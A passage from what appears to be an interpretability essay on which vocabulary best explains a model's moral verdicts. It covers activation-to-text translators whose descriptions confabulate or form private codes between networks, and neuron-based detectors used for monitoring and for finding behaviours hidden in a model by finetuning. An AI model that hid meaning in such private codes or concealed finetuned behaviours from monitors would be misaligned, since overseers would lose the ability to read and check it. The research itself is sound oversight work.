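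Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can identify a hidden state well enough to reconstruct it without correctly describing what the hidden state does. Their example is a model that answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first phrase describes how Texas comes into the answer. In the medicine case, "a duty to rescue outweighs the duty not to steal" and "someone takes medicine without paying and saves a child" might identify the same hidden state about equally well, in which case their scores would not show whether the model weighs duties.

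Measurements support this concern. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked descriptions from four released translators against the text the models had read. The text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93% of the claims. The descriptions were still informative, since another language model that saw only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates in 97 to 99% of cases. A hidden state may encode predictions about what comes next, so some of the unsupported claims may still describe it correctly. But when Lek and colleagues trained their own translators for three models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. They also cite an experiment in which translators with different starting points reconstructed hidden states about equally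 well, although their descriptions differed in plausibility.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims by replacing each with a false alternative. The reconstruction depended detectably on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made by a translator for Qwen2.5-7B. The true share is probably higher, because the test often missed information known to be present. In small artificial models whose content Dingeto knew exactly, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes in all five runs of standard training. The reconstructor relied on words that were false as descriptions, but a reconstructor trained separately mostly did not rely on them. The word "duty" in a description might therefore, like "lack", work as a signal between two networks without having its usual meaning.

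Translation is useful for generating hypotheses. It suggested that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 treated some English-speaking users as Russian, which led researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. They could confirm the explanation by looking at the data. Lindsey reports that translation is proving tractable and supports monitors that Anthropic already runs, but is not yet reliable enough to be a main defence.

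Translating a hidden state into words leaves open which vocabulary fits the model, and can easily hide that question, because the output is in ordinary words whatever the hidden state contains. A direct test would be to train one verbaliser on summaries about duties and another on summaries about harms and numbers. If hidden states could be reconstructed equally well from either verbaliser's output, we could not use this method to determine which vocabulary fits the model.

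Researchers can also edit a description and observe the effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a half-finished rhyme, reconstructed both versions and added the difference to the hidden state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Researchers could likewise remove "duty to rescue" from a description of the medicine sentence and see whether the verdict becomes less favourable. This would support the word "duty" only if the same edit also affected other cases of rescue and had little effect where an equally large benefit involves no duty.

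### The medicine verdict in three vocabularies

Suppose again that a model's approval score is 0.15 for stealing medicine that would save the child, 0.65 for buying it, and −0.25 for stealing medicine that is useless. Each vocabulary explains the approval of the theft differently:

| | Ethical terms | Situation-level terms | New word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | A duty to rescue outweighed the duty not to steal | Saving the child added 0.40, and stealing instead of buying subtracted 0.50 | The phrase had positive glim overall |
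| What an auditor can predict | Verdicts on other rescues, such as breaking a promise to save a life | Verdicts on edited versions of this case | The effect of any good or bad news in the phrase |
| What people can contest | Whether there is such a duty and how much it weighs | Whether the facts are right and deserve these weights | Whether glim should affect moral verdicts at all |
| How a developer could change the verdict | Write an instruction about the duty | Train on cases that differ in one fact | Adjust the feature inside the model |

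If one adds that there is a storm outside, the ethical and situation-level explanations predict no change in the score, because a storm has no bearing on duty or on the listed facts. The glim explanation predicts a lower score, because a storm is bad news. This difference is worth testing because some models use the same attention heads for thefts and raffles. If the score did fall, people would have good grounds to object, but they could explain their objection better by saying "bad weather makes the model disapprove" than by mentioning glim.

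A rescue that requires breaking a promise would test the ethical explanation. "Duty to rescue" implies that the model will treat saving a life similarly whether it requires stealing or breaking a promise. The situation-level explanation does not predict this, since its numbers come only from thefts and purchases. Ethical terms therefore yield predictions about more cases, but those predictions fail if the model does not group the cases as people do. The situation-level explanation is narrower and easier to get right. It could become more general if researchers measured the effect of saving a life in many settings and found that it stayed near 0.40.

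Ethical terms have an advantage for changing a model's reasoning because developers can use them in instructions. Such instructions worked for Xu and Sun where steering did not. They can work even if the terms don't describe the model's ordinary computation, because an instruction can introduce a consideration that the model would not otherwise have used.

### Choosing by purpose

When a feature is used to detect harmful text or behaviour, its accuracy matters more than its label. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used models' own neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model by finetuning it. Such a detector would work equally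 well if it were labelled with a number instead of the word "malice". But Shone and Dunlap did need words to build it, because they chose the neurons partly by machine-written descriptions.

This fits a wider change in the field. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress empirically. By that standard, an engineer investigating why a model's verdicts changed after an update should use whatever unit best predicts the change, even if it has no name. A psychologist comparing the model with people needs categories that apply to both, such as harmful and helpful side effects in the Knobe study.

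A claimant who wants to challenge a decision needs to know which facts counted against her, and then needs an ethical argument about whether they should have. In her case, it would be best to report the effect of the late form in plain factual terms and leave out "dishonest" unless tests support it. She can still argue that penalising someone for being in hospital is unfair, even if the model has no representation of fairness.

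Many organisations will need more than one vocabulary. A hospital might use an unnamed feature to flag risky advice from a chatbot, while telling patients that it monitors for "breaches of consent". It would then have to test whether the feature matches that description, by having people label a varied set of conversations and counting the breaches the feature misses, especially those in which nobody uses the word "consent".
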